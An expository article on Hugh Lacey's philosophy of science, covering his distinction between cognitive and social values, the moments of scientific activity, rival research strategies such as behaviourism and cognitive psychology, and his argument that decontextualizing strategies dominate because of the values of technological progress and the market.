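# Hugh Lacey on how values enter science: adopting strategies, accepting theories and applying knowledge

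## Lacey's question and the terms he uses

Hugh Lacey, born in 1939, is a philosopher of science and professor emeritus at Swarthmore College. Since the 1990s he has developed, largely with colleagues in São Paulo, an account of where ethical and social values belong in scientific work and where they do not. The account is his reply to the claim that science is value free, which usually means that a scientist's politics, religion or financial interests should not affect her conclusions about the world. *Far from Value-Free* (Chau 2015), a dissertation built around Lacey's work, gives the standard cautionary case, the Lysenko affair in the Soviet Union, in which political values backed by power determined which theories counted as scientific knowledge, whatever the evidence.

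### What "value free" means

Taken literally, the claim that science is value free is easy to refute. In Peruzzo Júnior and Lacey's interview *Hugh Lacey e a busca por uma epistemologia engajada* (2023), Lacey lists versions of it that fail immediately, including the idea that values play no part in judging scientific claims. Scientists judge theories by standards such as explanatory power, and a standard for what makes a theory good is a kind of value. Anyone who defends value freedom must therefore mean freedom from only certain values.

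Its defenders also accept a role for values in much of science, which their opponents sometimes overlook. In *Values and the Conduct of Science*, Lacey (1999) put their position as a "no-values" principle, that moral and social values should play no part in choosing theories or in setting the direction of fundamental research. They agree that ethics limits what experimenters may do, that social priorities affect funding, and that values guide applied research and its uses. They also know that scientists sometimes break the principle, but they call the breaches bias and recommend remedies such as double-blind trials. A corrupt drug study is therefore no argument against them. A critic has to show that social values should play a part in choosing theories or directing fundamental research, not merely that they sometimes do.

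Lacey divided the claim that science is value free into separate ideals, so that one could fail without the others failing. In the conclusion of *Is Science Value Free?* (1999), he named three. Impartiality is the ideal that scientists accept theories on evidence and cognitive values alone. Neutrality is the ideal that scientific knowledge as a whole serves all viable value outlooks more or less evenly. Autonomy is the ideal that research is free from outside interference in its methods, standards and priorities. In *O modelo das interações entre as atividades científicas e os valores*, Lacey and Mariconda (2014) added comprehensiveness, the ideal that scientists can in principle investigate any phenomenon and hope in the long run to reach impartial knowledge of it.

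The division lets Lacey assess impartiality, autonomy and neutrality separately. He told Peruzzo Júnior that most current research satisfies impartiality, but that research on the risks of new technologies is an exception. He finds autonomy hard to formulate in a way that people would generally endorse. He thinks neutrality is largely ignored in practice but still worth pursuing.

Readers have disagreed about which side this puts him on. Vacura (2018), in *Lacey's Concept of Value-Free Science*, calls him one of the main supporters of value-free science, and quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who described him as probably its "most careful examiner and defender" since the 1990s. Chau objects that Lacey firmly answers no to the question in his book's title, and that critics misread him because he keeps one part of the value-free ideal, impartiality. Chau is right about Lacey's answer,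 because the traditional ideal also bars social values from deciding how scientists approach their subject, and Lacey rejects that restriction outright.

### Cognitive values and social values

The mixed verdict depends on distinguishing two kinds of value. Cognitive values are the criteria by which scientists judge a theory as knowledge. Empirical adequacy (agreement with the data) is the clearest example, along with explanatory power, predictive power and consistency. Social values are the features that people think make a society good, such as respect for human rights, social justice or economic progress. Lacey uses a separate term, "ethical values", for values such as honesty and solidarity, which concern how people should behave. Since he contrasts both social and ethical values with cognitive values, "social values" here covers all non-cognitive values.

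Lacey (2003), in *Existe uma distinção relevante entre valores cognitivos e sociais?*, gave both kinds the same logical form. Let F stand for a type of thing that can be good or bad of its type, and let v be a feature that F can have to a greater or lesser degree. A person X holds v as a value of F if and only if:

1. X wants F to have v to a high degree;
2. X believes that having v to a high degree is part of what makes a good F;
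3. X is committed, other things being equal, to acting so as to raise or maintain the degree to which F has v.

A social value is a characteristic that people value in a society, and a cognitive value is one that they value in an accepted theory. A person who holds respect for human rights as a social value wants her society to respect them, thinks a good society does so, and will act to promote that respect. A physicist who holds predictive power as a cognitive value has the same three attitudes towards the predictive power of the theories that physicists accept.

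Lacey often uses a consequence of the middle condition, which is that nobody can sensibly believe a feature helps to make a good F if no F could ever have it. The total elimination of injustice is therefore not a social value on his account, because it is impossible, though a drastic reduction could be one. Certainty is not a cognitive value, because scientific methods do not produce theories that anyone knows for certain. Evidence can thus count against holding a value, even though it never dictates which values to hold. In Lacey's example, an economic arrangement that people prize turns out to be a significant cause of large-scale hunger, so those who also want to end hunger have to give something up.

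Lacey separates value judgments from statements about how far a value is realised. Social scientists can investigate how well a country respects human rights, and whether it did so better twenty years ago, because these are factual questions. Saying that it respects them well enough is a value judgment.

None of this shows that the two kinds of value differ in a way that matters for science, since a criterion of usefulness would fit the same form. Lacey's substantive claim is that serving a social value is not itself a cognitive value. A theory of infection may be valuable to society because it leads to a vaccine, but this is part of what Lacey calls the theory's significance and is no evidence that the theory is correct. He bases the exclusion on the aim of science, which he takes to be well-confirmed understanding of an ever wider range of phenomena. A criterion counts as a cognitive value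 only if theories that satisfy it serve that aim.

Philosophers have never agreed on a full list of cognitive values. The candidates Vacura collects include certainty (Descartes), a high degree of falsifiability (Karl Popper), and accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (Thomas Kuhn). Lacey offers his own list without committing himself to it, which Vacura takes as a sign that the concept is unclear. For Lacey, a criterion qualifies if historians need it to explain the choices scientists have made between theories, and if someone can defend it as a mark of sound understanding. The defence matters because scientists may have relied for centuries on a criterion that was really social. The lack of a settled list leaves borderline cases open to dispute, but it is not a serious defect by itself, since agreement with data is clearly a cognitive value and commercial promise clearly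 is not.

### Value outlooks

A value outlook is a connected set of values that people hold and institutions embody. In Lacey and Mendonça's *Entrevista com Hugh Lacey* (2021), Lacey says that holding a value involves desire, belief and commitment. He contrasts this with the common view that values are personal preferences, which keeps only the desire and so implies that reasons can't support or challenge values. On his account, the beliefs in an outlook can be right or wrong. For example, people who hold what he calls the values of technological progress, an outlook that prizes control of natural objects for its own sake, typically assume that technology can solve the world's major problems, and this assumption can be studied empirically.

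The definition includes institutions because they make outlooks last. Lacey notes that people sometimes hold certain values, and not others, because the institutions they take part in embody those values. In his usual example, an agribusiness company embodies the values of capital and the market, while rural social movements in Brazil embody a rival outlook that combines social justice, democratic participation and environmental sustainability. He openly supports the rival outlook and says that Brazilian movements influenced by liberation theology deepened his commitment to it.

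### How Lacey came to the model

Lacey studied mathematics and then the history and philosophy of science at the University of Melbourne, and took his doctorate at Indiana University in 1966. His first publications, on the philosophy of mathematics and physics, were by his own description quite conventional. His views on values were conventional too. In the interview with Mendonça, he recalls thinking that ethical and social values entered science only through the choice of research problems and the ethics of doing research, a position close to the one he later attacked.

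Lacey changed his mind while teaching at the University of São Paulo, where the psychology department invited him in 1970 to give a graduate course on the philosophy of psychology. He built the course around the conflict between B. F. Skinner and Noam Chomsky. Skinner, a behaviourist, explained behaviour by its relation to the environment, while Chomsky explained the ability to use language by structures in the mind. Lacey found that he could not account for the details of their dispute by treating it as two theories competing over one body of evidence. The two schools admitted different kinds of theory and looked for different kinds of data. He later described them as working under different strategies. A strategy limits the kinds of theory a research project may consider and selects the kinds of data it seeks. He also concluded that values helped explain why each side worked as it did.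 The behaviourists' strategy, which he describes as very rigid, went together with an interest in controlling behaviour.

After moving to Swarthmore in 1972, Lacey pursued the idea with the psychologist Barry Schwartz, at first only for psychology. From the 1980s he extended it to science in general. He drew partly on Kuhn, who had argued that scientists work within paradigms. *The Social Location of Scientific Practices* (Lacey 2006) presents the strategy as one aspect of a paradigm, a third element of method alongside theory and data. In São Paulo in 1996 he gave his first course on what became the model, and he published *Is Science Value Free?* in 1999.

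The later versions owe much to Pablo Mariconda, a philosopher at the University of São Paulo who had been among Lacey's first students there. Their collaboration grew closer after Lacey retired early from Swarthmore in 2003. Mariconda gave the model its name, "the model of the interactions between scientific activities and values", and the two published a standard version of it in 2014.

### The moments of scientific activity

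The model divides scientific activity into moments, meaning logically distinct kinds of decision, and Lacey asks whether social values have a legitimate role in each. The number of moments has changed over the years. In the 1999 paper Lacey distinguished two moments on the way to choosing a theory, adopting a strategy and then accepting or rejecting theories within it. The 2003 paper adds a third, the application of knowledge, and Lacey and Mariconda distinguish five.

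| Moment | Three-moment version (2003) | Five-moment version (2014) | Legitimate role for social values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a strategy | Included | Included | Yes, provided the strategy proves fruitful in the long run |
| Conducting research | Not listed separately | Included | Yes, for example in choosing particular problems and protecting human rights in experiments |
| Accepting theories | Included | Included | No; only data and cognitive values count |
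| Disseminating results | Not listed separately | Included | Yes, in questions about publication, teaching and informing the public |
| Applying knowledge | Included | Included | Yes, in deciding whose interests to serve and whether a use is legitimate |

The larger number does not reflect a change in Lacey's view. He had already said in 2003 that further moments could be added, such as the choice of specific problems. The single "no" in the table means only that social values are not among the criteria for judging a theory. They may still explain why scientists developed that theory and left another unexplored.

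The rows are not in chronological order, because decisions of different kinds overlap and people often make them together. Suppose a company wants to sell seed for crops that tolerate its own herbicide. It invests in molecular biology because it expects to sell the product, so it is already considering application when it adopts a strategy, long before there is any result to apply. Its scientists then test whether the modified plants survive spraying, and someone must also decide whether farmers ought to grow them. Even if one committee dealt with all of this in an afternoon, the decisions would remain distinct because different reasons bear on each. Expected sales may be a reason for the company to take up molecular biology, but they are no reason to believe that the plants survive.

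The traditional view and the model agree on most of the table. As Lacey and Mariconda observe, nobody denies that social values have a place in conducting research, disseminating results and applying them. The traditional view excludes these values from adopting strategies and accepting theories, and the model departs from it only over adopting strategies. This difference has large consequences because a strategy fixes in advance what sorts of thing the research can discover. Many scientists do not recognise that they have a choice of strategy, and regard their field's strategy as settled by its history.

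Meckien (2014), in *Hugh Lacey's Model to Analyze the Relationship between Values and Scientific Endeavor*, presents an interview in which Lacey disagrees with two opposing camps. The heirs of logical positivism, the movement that grew out of the Vienna Circle, rarely distinguished adopting a strategy from accepting a theory. They built the limits of a particular strategy into their idea of a scientific theory, which hid any link between the strategy and a value outlook. The writers whom Lacey calls postmodernists saw the link clearly, but they also let social values influence how theories are judged, and some of them dismissed established results because of their ties to capital. Lacey wants to be able to say both that an institution has put nearly all its effort into one kind of agricultural research for commercial reasons and that its findings are correct.

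Lacey argues that social values may properly influence which strategies scientists adopt and how people apply the results, but not whether a theory counts as established knowledge. This position requires that scientists have a real choice of strategy, and that the values influencing that choice don't affect how theories are judged. He adds that modern science relies almost exclusively on decontextualizing strategies, which represent phenomena by underlying structure, process and law, apart from their human and ecological setting. In his view, the value placed on technological control sustains this dominance.

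## Adopting a research strategy

Lacey and Mariconda point out that by limiting the kinds of theory a research project may consider, a strategy also determines which concepts, models, experiments and simulations researchers can use, and what kinds of possibility they can identify. A possibility is something that a thing could do or become in the right conditions. In selecting data, a strategy also determines which aspects of a phenomenon researchers observe at all. "Theory" here means any organised body of hypotheses, explanations and claims about what is possible, so the definition of a strategy applies even to fields without grand theories.

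In *The Behavioral Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (2003), Lacey argues that values can be a primary reason for doing research under a particular strategy, as well as being served by scientific knowledge when people apply it. He thinks this holds in every science but matters especially in the behavioural and cognitive ones. The rivalry between behaviourist and cognitive psychology is a good test of each part of his account.

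Suppose a three-year-old says "goed" instead of "went". Behaviourists look for an explanation in the child's interactions with her environment, such as what she has heard, what happened just before she spoke and how listeners have responded to her in the past. Their data are what she says, how often she says it, and how the frequency changes when the responses change. They will not consider the explanation that she has a rule in her mind. Skinner accused cognitive scientists of speculating about internal processes they had no proper means of observing.

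Cognitive psychologists do consider such rules. They may take "goed" as evidence that the child has worked out the rule for forming the English past tense and is applying it too widely, since she is unlikely to have learned the word from adults. They collect such errors, along with reaction times and speakers' judgments about which sentences are grammatical, as clues to what goes on in the mind.

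Lacey thinks that research cannot begin without a strategy, because the aim of understanding the world is too general to guide it. Someone who set out simply to understand the child's speech would not know what to write down. She could record the child's words, pitch, hesitations or brain activity, or what the parents did next, and she could describe each of these in many ways. Cognitive values can't help her choose, because they rank theories in the light of data and she doesn't have either yet. Lacey concluded in 1999 that cognitive values alone cannot settle which strategy to adopt.

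Even data that a researcher takes from others was collected under some strategy, and Lacey observes that researchers who inherit data are often unaware of what the selection left out. His argument establishes that research needs some restrictions on theory and data, but it does not yet show that social values have a legitimate role in choosing them.

### Topics, methods and paradigms

A topic does not determine a strategy, since both schools can study children's speech. One strategy also covers many topics. For example, behaviourists have studied pigeons, classrooms and addiction in much the same way. Methods are more specific than strategies, and psychologists of either school can film children, run controlled experiments and use the same statistical tests. Lacey and Mariconda therefore separate the choice of strategy from the choice of specific methods, which they place under conducting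 research.

Researchers can adopt a strategy without committing themselves to a general view of what exists. Schwartz and Lacey (1984), in *Behaviorism*, replied to a reviewer, Hayes, who had accused them of obliterating the distinction between behaviour theory as a science and behaviourism as a philosophical world view. Lacey's later account allows for that distinction, because a psychologist can look only for environmental causes of behaviour without claiming that there are no others. Researchers who come to regard such a world view as essential to science, as in Lacey's example of behaviourism, mistake the possibilities that their strategy can reveal for all the possibilities there are.

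Lantiman, in *Pluralidade de estratégias e adoção de um paradigma*, compares strategies with the Kuhnian paradigms from which Lacey started. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a set of shared achievements that gives a scientific community model solutions to its problems for a time. During what he called normal science, researchers work on the puzzles that the paradigm defines. Kuhn admitted that this drastically narrows their vision, but he thought the narrowing essential because it makes them study a small part of nature in a depth they would never otherwise reach.

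Lacey keeps Kuhn's idea of narrowing but drops the assumption that a mature field works under one paradigm at a time. For Kuhn, a paradigm lasts until it can no longer deal with the problems that arise, and after a period of crisis another replaces it. Lacey thinks researchers can pursue several strategies at once, so they have to ask which ones to choose and whether those are compatible. People often describe the rise of cognitive psychology in the 1950s and 1960s as a revolution that overthrew behaviourism, which fits Kuhn's account. If Lacey is right, behaviourism could lose its dominance and still be a legitimate strategy for the phenomena it suits.

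Kuhn and Lacey also differ over how separate rival paradigms or strategies are. As Lantiman presents them, Kuhn's rival paradigms are different views of the world that scientists cannot compare. Lacey counts consistency with accepted theories as a cognitive value, whichever strategy produced those theories. A cognitive theory of habit that contradicted well-established findings about rewards would therefore lose credit, even though behaviourists had made the findings. This assumes that claims made under different strategies share enough vocabulary to contradict each other, which a follower of Kuhn might dispute.

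### Reasons for adopting a strategy

Lacey and Mariconda use "strategic pluralism" to mean the combination of three claims: a strategy must suit the phenomena under study, different phenomena may need different strategies, and adopting a strategy and holding a value outlook can reinforce each other. They expect little opposition to the first two. Physicists studying planets and biologists studying genes obviously need different kinds of theory and data. Their model adds the third claim, and they interpret the first two in light of it.

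Researchers choosing a strategy often find it hard to judge which one is suitable. In *Behavior, Cognition And Theories Of Choice*, Lacey and Rachlin (1978) considered the philosopher Jerry Fodor's objection that behaviourism could not explain how people choose in certain situations. They argued that the objection counted only against reductionist forms of behaviourism, and that Skinner's was not reductionist and could interpret human choices of varying complexity. Skinner's behaviourism had difficulty with some aspects of verbal behaviour, but so did cognitive theories. Lacey and Rachlin saw no reason in principle why either approach could not account for complex human behaviour, but thought neither was yet developed enough to do so. A psychologist at the time could therefore not have chosen between them on the basis of which one suited the phenomena.

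Social values influence which phenomena people most want to understand. A head teacher who wants an orderly classroom has a reason to ask how rewards change conduct, while a speech therapist may have more reason to ask how children acquire grammar. The strategy then has to fit the question. In *Entre conhecimento e valores*, Mariconda (2023) describes Lacey's recent proposal to redirect research in response to climate change, hunger and epidemics by first changing its priorities and then fitting strategies to them. The proposal also requires universities and funders to change the values they embody, since those values helped to set the existing priorities.

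In psychology, the values are tied to beliefs about people. Lacey (1980), in *Psychological Conflict And Human Nature*, argued that nobody can reasonably choose between Skinner's and Chomsky's theories without reference to a conception of human nature. Each man's methods, idea of science and attitude to control fitted together with such a conception. Skinner saw arranging the environment to produce better conduct as a natural use of psychology. Chomsky emphasised an inborn capacity to use language creatively and was hostile to projects for controlling people. His approach suits an outlook that values people's ability to act on their own understanding, though the fit is looser than in Skinner's case, because advertisers can also use research on memory and attention.

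At that time Lacey described value judgments as entering into theory choice, because he had not yet separated adopting a strategy from accepting a theory.

Value outlooks and research strategies reinforce each other. People who hold a value outlook have a reason to support the strategy that investigates what matters to them. Knowledge gained under that strategy then tends to serve their projects, and successful projects strengthen the institutions that embody the outlook and can fund more research of the same kind. Individual scientists need not care about this, and Lacey and Mariconda note that much basic research goes on without regard to application. The strategy also does not logically imply the outlook. Lacey (1999), in *Scientific Understanding And The Control Of Nature*, used the phrase "elective affinity" for the case he studies most, that of decontextualizing strategies and the control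 of nature.

Lacey and Schwartz think behaviourist principles hold only in settings where outsiders impose and vary the rewards without being subject to them, and those inside have no effective alternative. A laboratory cage is like this, and a factory that pays by the piece comes close. If managers used behaviourist findings to run more workplaces this way, the findings would be true of more of human life, and the approach would look more sensible. However, Lacey and Schwartz base their claim that the principles are limited to such settings on historical and sociological considerations, so a behaviourist could fairly ask for experiments in ordinary social life before accepting it.

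Evidence can weaken the case for a strategy by counting against the outlook behind it. If research showed that Skinner's conception of human nature was badly wrong, people who favoured his strategy because of that conception would lose a reason for it, even if the strategy kept producing good results about pigeons. A strategy may be unable to test the beliefs that make it attractive, so Lacey wants research to proceed under enough different strategies for scientists to investigate the beliefs behind each outlook.

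Finally, a strategy must be fruitful, whatever value outlook supports it. A strategy is fruitful if research under it produces, and continues to produce, theories that satisfy the cognitive values to a high degree. Lacey holds that researchers have a compelling reason to drop a strategy that remains unfruitful after enough time and adequate support. The failure of one theory isn't enough reason to drop it, since other theories developed under the same strategy may do better.

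Behaviourism would be fruitful if it produced a growing body of well-confirmed laws about how rewards affect behaviour, and these laws correctly predicted results for new species and settings. Cognitive psychology would be fruitful if its theories of mental rules and processes predicted errors or judgments nobody has yet recorded. Schwartz and Lacey criticised behaviourism but still credited it with many substantive empirical claims that are true in at least some circumstances, and they found its limitations instructive. Their judgment would justify continuing behaviourist research where it works, but not assuming that it extends to language.

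Some behaviourists do not accept this standard. Hayes and Brownstein, in *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science*, hold that the purposes of science are primarily prediction and control, and that mental explanations are counterproductive for anyone who adopts the two together as a single criterion. Some behaviourists in the same tradition add that a scientist's goals express personal values, which she cannot defend and may keep private, and that a claim is true when it achieves those goals. On this view, the interest in control helps determine which theories are correct, so adopting a strategy is no longer separate from accepting a theory.

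*Skinner On The Prediction And Control Of Behavior* (1979) accepts that a theory must predict, but argues that prediction and control together are not a neutral criterion, because the criterion makes sense only to someone who already shares Skinner's conception of human beings. Lacey's model handles this dispute by treating an interest in control as a reason to adopt behaviourism but not to believe its theories. This seems right for the child who says "goed", since the claim that she is following a rule could be well supported even if nobody knew how to change the rule.

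The weak point of the fruitfulness test is that it has no deadline. Supporters of a failing strategy can always ask for more time or blame poor funding, and sometimes they will be right. Chomsky published his attack on Skinner's account of language in 1959, and nearly twenty years later Lacey and Rachlin still thought it too early to decide between the approaches. The test works best on strategies that have had generous support for decades. It can't be used against a strategy that nobody has funded, and Lacey accepts that only research under an untried strategy can show whether it is fruitful.

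### Conducting research under a strategy

Psychologists who have adopted a strategy still have to decide what in particular to study. A behaviourist may choose to work with pigeons or with children who have trouble reading, and either way she will look for laws connecting behaviour with rewards. Her choice affects what she learns about but not the kinds of theory and data she admits, so it is part of conducting research rather than adopting a strategy. Social values are a proper reason for choosing the children.

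Ethics also limits how researchers may obtain data. Raising a child without letting her hear speech might reveal a good deal about how much of language is inborn, but no ethics committee would permit it. When ethical limits rule out a test, Lacey says, scientists may have to suspend judgment on a theory until someone finds an acceptable way to test it. The limits themselves are not evidence for or against the theory.

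Lacey also discusses animal experiments, on which behaviourists have relied heavily. He regards animal well-being as a value, but subordinate to human life and well-being. He thinks researchers should use as few animals as they can, avoid suffering where possible, and use none where alternative methods exist or where the research serves the market more than human needs, as in testing new cosmetics. He has less sympathy with the complaint that many animal experiments are useless. Many merely disconfirm a hypothesis or repeat an earlier result, but nobody can tell in advance which will prove useful. He prefers that scientific institutions regulate themselves and that the state intervene only when they have clearly failed to do so.

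Values also help keep tests fair. Researchers and the people who pay them have careers and interests to protect, and a funder, for example, may not want a study of a product's risks to be completed. Lacey and Mariconda report disagreement about the best protection against such pressures. Some people rely on scientists' commitment to a professional ethos, while others want democratic supervision of institutions that include researchers with different value outlooks and encourage them to criticise one another. Lacey himself recommended in 1999 that a research community include people with a variety of outlooks. A department of convinced behaviourists could be completely honest and still never think of the experiment that would count against its favourite theory. Including a critic makes that experiment more likely, and the critic's values do not affect its result.

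### Telling one strategy from two

It is unclear from Lacey's definition how much two research programmes must differ to count as having different strategies. If any difference in admissible theories or data were enough, two cognitive laboratories would have different strategies as soon as one began to use brain scans, and choosing a strategy would be hard to distinguish from choosing a method. Lacey and Mariconda use the word "strategy" on several scales. They treat Newtonian mechanics, molecular chemistry, quantum mechanics and genetics as having different strategies, but also treat all four as varieties of decontextualizing strategy. Decontextualizing research can also have a subordinate place in the study of whole farming systems, so one strategy can contain another.

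*Teleological Behaviorism And The Intentional Scheme* (Lacey, 1995) criticises a version of behaviourism that, unlike Skinner's, recognises that an adequate account of human behaviour needs mental terms. Lacey argues that it fails because it still denies any essential role to the agent's own perspective. This version is an awkward case for the definition of a strategy. Read literally, the definition makes it a new strategy, because it admits explanations that Skinner excluded, but it shares with Skinner's version the exclusion that Lacey thinks matters most.

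We can't settle such cases by vocabulary either. Hayes and Brownstein think it often worthwhile to restate talk of the mind as talk about relations between behaviours. They and a cognitive psychologist could both study what a person reports thinking before she acts, and would disagree only over whether the explanation can stop at the thought. Hayes and Brownstein think it can't, because the analysis must also explain what produces the relation between the thought and the act.

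Cognitive psychology is not uniform either. Lacey objects to the view, common among cognitive scientists, that explanations in terms of beliefs and intentions must either reduce to accounts gained under decontextualizing strategies or be replaced by them. Cognitive psychologists who hold this view have much in common with behaviourists, unlike those who treat people's reasons as irreducible. So although the rise of cognitive psychology brought the mind back into psychology, it was not in itself a move towards context-sensitive research.

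Others have stretched the notion further. In Mariconda's collection, Miguel Said Vieira studies a dispute among developers of the free operating system Linux about the component that decides which running program gets the processor next. Vieira treats it as a case of strategic pluralism because it set the values of companies against those of a volunteer community. The two sides' values plainly conflicted, but it is less clear that they restricted theories or selected data in different ways. If they didn't, "strategy" here means little more than "approach".

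The vagueness weakens the fruitfulness test most. If "behaviourism" means only Skinner's programme, its difficulties with language count heavily against using it to study language. If the name also covers every later version, including those that refer to beliefs and intentions, behaviourism can hardly fail, because its supporters can absorb whatever works elsewhere. Before judging whether a strategy is fruitful, researchers need to settle which changes would amount to abandoning it.

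Lacey asks researchers to define their strategy explicitly enough for others to assess the grounds for adopting it. One way to do this is to compare strategies on a particular question. Behaviourists and cognitive psychologists use different strategies to explain why a child says "goed", because behaviourists exclude an answer that cognitive psychologists admit. If they study whether praise makes the child talk more, both may run the same experiment and accept the same result, so the difference hardly matters. This comparison gives no way of counting the strategies in a field, but Lacey's main argument does not depend on counting them. It requires only cases in which a strategy rules out an answer that people have reason to look for, and in which their values affect whether anyone looks.

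## Why decontextualizing strategies dominate

In Lacey's view, natural scientists have made a choice like the one that divided behaviourists from cognitive psychologists, and nearly all of them work under decontextualizing strategies, which he earlier called materialist strategies.

### What the strategies keep and remove

A decontextualizing strategy admits only theories that represent phenomena by their underlying order. This order consists of structures and their components, their processes and interactions, and the laws, usually mathematical, that govern them. *Scientific research, technological innovation and the agenda of social justice* (Lacey, 2014) describes a matching restriction on data, which are generally quantitative and come from measuring instruments, experiments and computer-assisted procedures. Researchers leave out a thing's connections with human action, its value, its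 sensory qualities, its place in social arrangements, and any possibilities it has only because of its particular setting.

Virologists describe the influenza virus by the structure of its proteins, the way these attach to cells and the rate at which its genes mutate. Such theories hold wherever the virus occurs, so a laboratory in one country can use a gene sequence from another. But an epidemic also has social causes, which may include crowded housing and the loss of pay for people who stay at home. Lacey and Mariconda point out that decontextualizing strategies cannot be used to investigate the social causes of an influenza epidemic, or the conditions for protecting public health in poor regions.

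Decontextualizing strategies vary. Newton's methods replaced those of Descartes because they could explain the motions of the planets. Quantum physicists admitted laws that give only probabilities, and some theoretical biologists have rejected reductionism in favour of highly complex mathematical models. Lacey distinguishes decontextualizing from reductionism, which he thinks ignores a whole system's influence on its parts. A theory can allow for that influence and still leave out the human or ecological setting.

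He also grants that the strategies have been extraordinarily successful. In *The Social Location of Scientific Practices*, Lacey says that only "idle skepticism" would now doubt the existence of atoms, and he sees no reason to expect future strategies to overturn well-tested results of this kind. In *Reflections on science and technoscience* (2012), he treats Newton's theory as practically certain for projectiles and most planetary motion, although physicists have replaced it as a general theory. So his argument about dominance does not depend on faulting the knowledge these strategies have produced.

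Context-sensitive strategies study phenomena together with the ecological or social setting that partly makes them what they are. Their data can be qualitative and include interpretations of what people are doing. Lacey thinks these strategies are necessary for studying human action, social history, sustainable farming systems and the social effects of new technologies. They can also use numbers and experiments. Researchers in agroecology, which studies farms as ecological and social systems, count pests, compare yields statistically and change one part of a farm to see what happens to the rest.

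Scientific research itself is a phenomenon of this kind. To explain why a physicist built a particular apparatus, we have to mention what she wanted to find out. Decontextualizing theories exclude intentions, so they can't explain the activity that produces them.

Lacey acknowledges that researchers already use context-sensitive strategies in the social sciences, psychology, ecology and parts of evolutionary biology. His claim that decontextualizing strategies are almost exclusive is therefore plausible only for the natural sciences. Elsewhere, these strategies dominate by having higher status. Lacey and Mariconda say that many people doubt the scientific standing of the social sciences, and that regulators take their results less seriously. They think scientists have come to treat decontextualization as part of the definition of science, so that a context-sensitive study can be empirical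 and well tested yet not count as scientific.

### The values of technological progress

The outlook that Lacey connects with these strategies is the values of technological progress. He has listed its contents several times. The longest list dates from 2020, when Lacey, in *Os valores do progresso tecnocientífico e os pressupostos da sua sustentação*, named six things that people with this outlook regard as universal values:

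1. exercising control over natural objects;
2. increasing the human capacity for such control by producing innovations;
3. using these innovations in more and more areas of life, and organising society increasingly around them and the networks they need;
4. doing research that can inform such innovations;
5. defining human, social and ecological problems in terms that allow solutions drawn from this research;
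6. establishing and maintaining the conditions, including ways of living and working, that innovations need in order to function well.

For influenza, the fifth item would lead people to define an epidemic as the lack of a good vaccine rather than as a result of bad housing. The sixth would lead them to build the refrigerated storage and transport that the vaccine requires.

Lacey says that probably every value outlook includes control over natural objects, and that many include the other items in a qualified form. But people who hold the values of technological progress do not generally subordinate them to any others. Someone who just wants useful results wants a vaccine because fewer people will fall ill, and would be just as pleased with better ventilation if it worked as well. Someone who holds these values also wants fewer people to fall ill, but regards the vaccine as progress in itself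 and looks for that sort of solution first.

The two attitudes are hard to tell apart when a vaccine is plainly the best answer because, as Lacey notes, it serves both the values of technological progress and those of medicine. People who hold the values of technological progress also need not approve of every invention, and can support a ban on biological weapons. The difference appears when technological progress conflicts with other values. Lacey's examples include mining, agriculture and power generation, where people have often sacrificed indigenous rights, safety at work or sustainability because respecting them would have hindered technological progress.

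Lacey suggests qualified versions of the second and third items that people who reject the outlook could accept. They could value a greater capacity for control if it can be spread to everyone, and welcome innovations that improve life in ways the people affected have identified. Vaccines could easily meet both conditions.

Fernandez (2003), in *Isenção ou Inserção de Valores na Ciência?*, reports that Lacey, describing this outlook in 1999, ranked expanding our capacity to control above exercising control. The outlook therefore goes beyond usefulness, because someone who accepts this ranking has a reason to develop a new technique before anybody has found a use for it.

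### The circuit

Lacey and Mariconda present decontextualizing strategies and these values as reinforcing each other in a closed circuit of research, application and institutional support. One can start at any point in the circuit and follow it in either direction.

Research under a decontextualizing strategy produces theories about what things can do because of their structure. Lacey follows the philosopher Nancy Cartwright in describing much of this as knowledge of capacities, meaning the effects that things tend to have under specified conditions, typically experimental ones. For instance, a virologist might learn that antibodies to a certain protein stop a virus from entering cells.

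Such knowledge lends itself to application because the experimenter has already intervened and obtained the effect. An engineer or a vaccine manufacturer tries to produce the effect outside the laboratory, often by recreating some of its conditions. According to Lacey, the control that matters to people who hold the values of technological progress is the kind that experimenters demonstrate and working technology provides. He does not claim that all technology arises this way, since some owes more to practical ingenuity than to theory.

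Successful applications then strengthen the institutions that embody the values. Lacey says that an institution embodies a value when it openly promotes it, depends on people in certain roles to act on it, and reinforces their commitment to it. A company or ministry whose main business is developing new technology can fit this description, and it gains money and prestige when its products work. People who hold the values are also more willing to judge new applications legitimate. As they reorganise farms, factories and homes to suit the technology, more of the world comes to resemble the conditions the theories describe, much as managers could make a workplace more like a behaviourist's laboratory.

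These institutions in turn fund research under the same strategies and train the people who do it. Lacey and Mariconda add that scientists educated and employed in such institutions find it difficult to think or act outside the circuit. A young virologist may never consider studying housing, because nothing in her training presented it as part of her subject.

Some applications also become research instruments. Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the molecular scale, became possible only after someone had built instruments that could move single molecules. Computers let researchers analyse more data than anyone could handle by hand. Lacey observes that building such equipment itself increases the power to observe and intervene, so the research serves the values of technological progress even before it produces a result.

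Applied science supplies research with instruments, but this doesn't show that values influence the choice of strategy, because someone who cared only about understanding nature would want a better microscope just as much. Lacey recognises this when he distinguishes the view that applied science merely provides tools for research from the view that it also affects the basic method researchers adopt. His explanation needs the second view, so it depends mainly on the claim that institutions favour decontextualizing strategies because of the values they embody. This claim is the hardest part of the circuit to establish, since an institution that cared only about results might support much the same research.

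Decontextualizing research and its practical uses are most closely linked in what Lacey calls technoscience. In this kind of research, scientists rely on the most advanced technology to make their instruments, and often the objects they study, and they keep practical uses and economic growth closely in view. Nanotechnology is his standard example. Not all decontextualizing research is technoscience. Lacey says that until the middle of the nineteenth century, practical application was largely a distant prospect for scientists, whereas in technoscience it strongly shapes their immediate agenda.

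### Capital and the market

Today the main institutions that promote technological progress are also committed to what Lacey calls the values of capital and the market, such as economic growth, competition, profit and private property. Most products of technoscience are things for sale. Lacey gives the example of a company that funds work on a vaccine and steers it towards a profitable version when a cheaper one is possible. Drug companies have little interest in diseases that mainly affect poor people, because they expect to earn too little from a cure.

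This addition complicates his explanation. People who hold the values of technological progress characteristically do not subordinate them to other values, yet a company that drops a promising drug because it would be unprofitable subordinates them to profit. Lacey acknowledges the difficulty and says that where such subordination becomes general, the values of capital and the market have replaced those of technological progress. The two sets of values can also conflict, as when, he says, large oil and coal companies delayed the development of green technologies that threatened their dominance of energy production.

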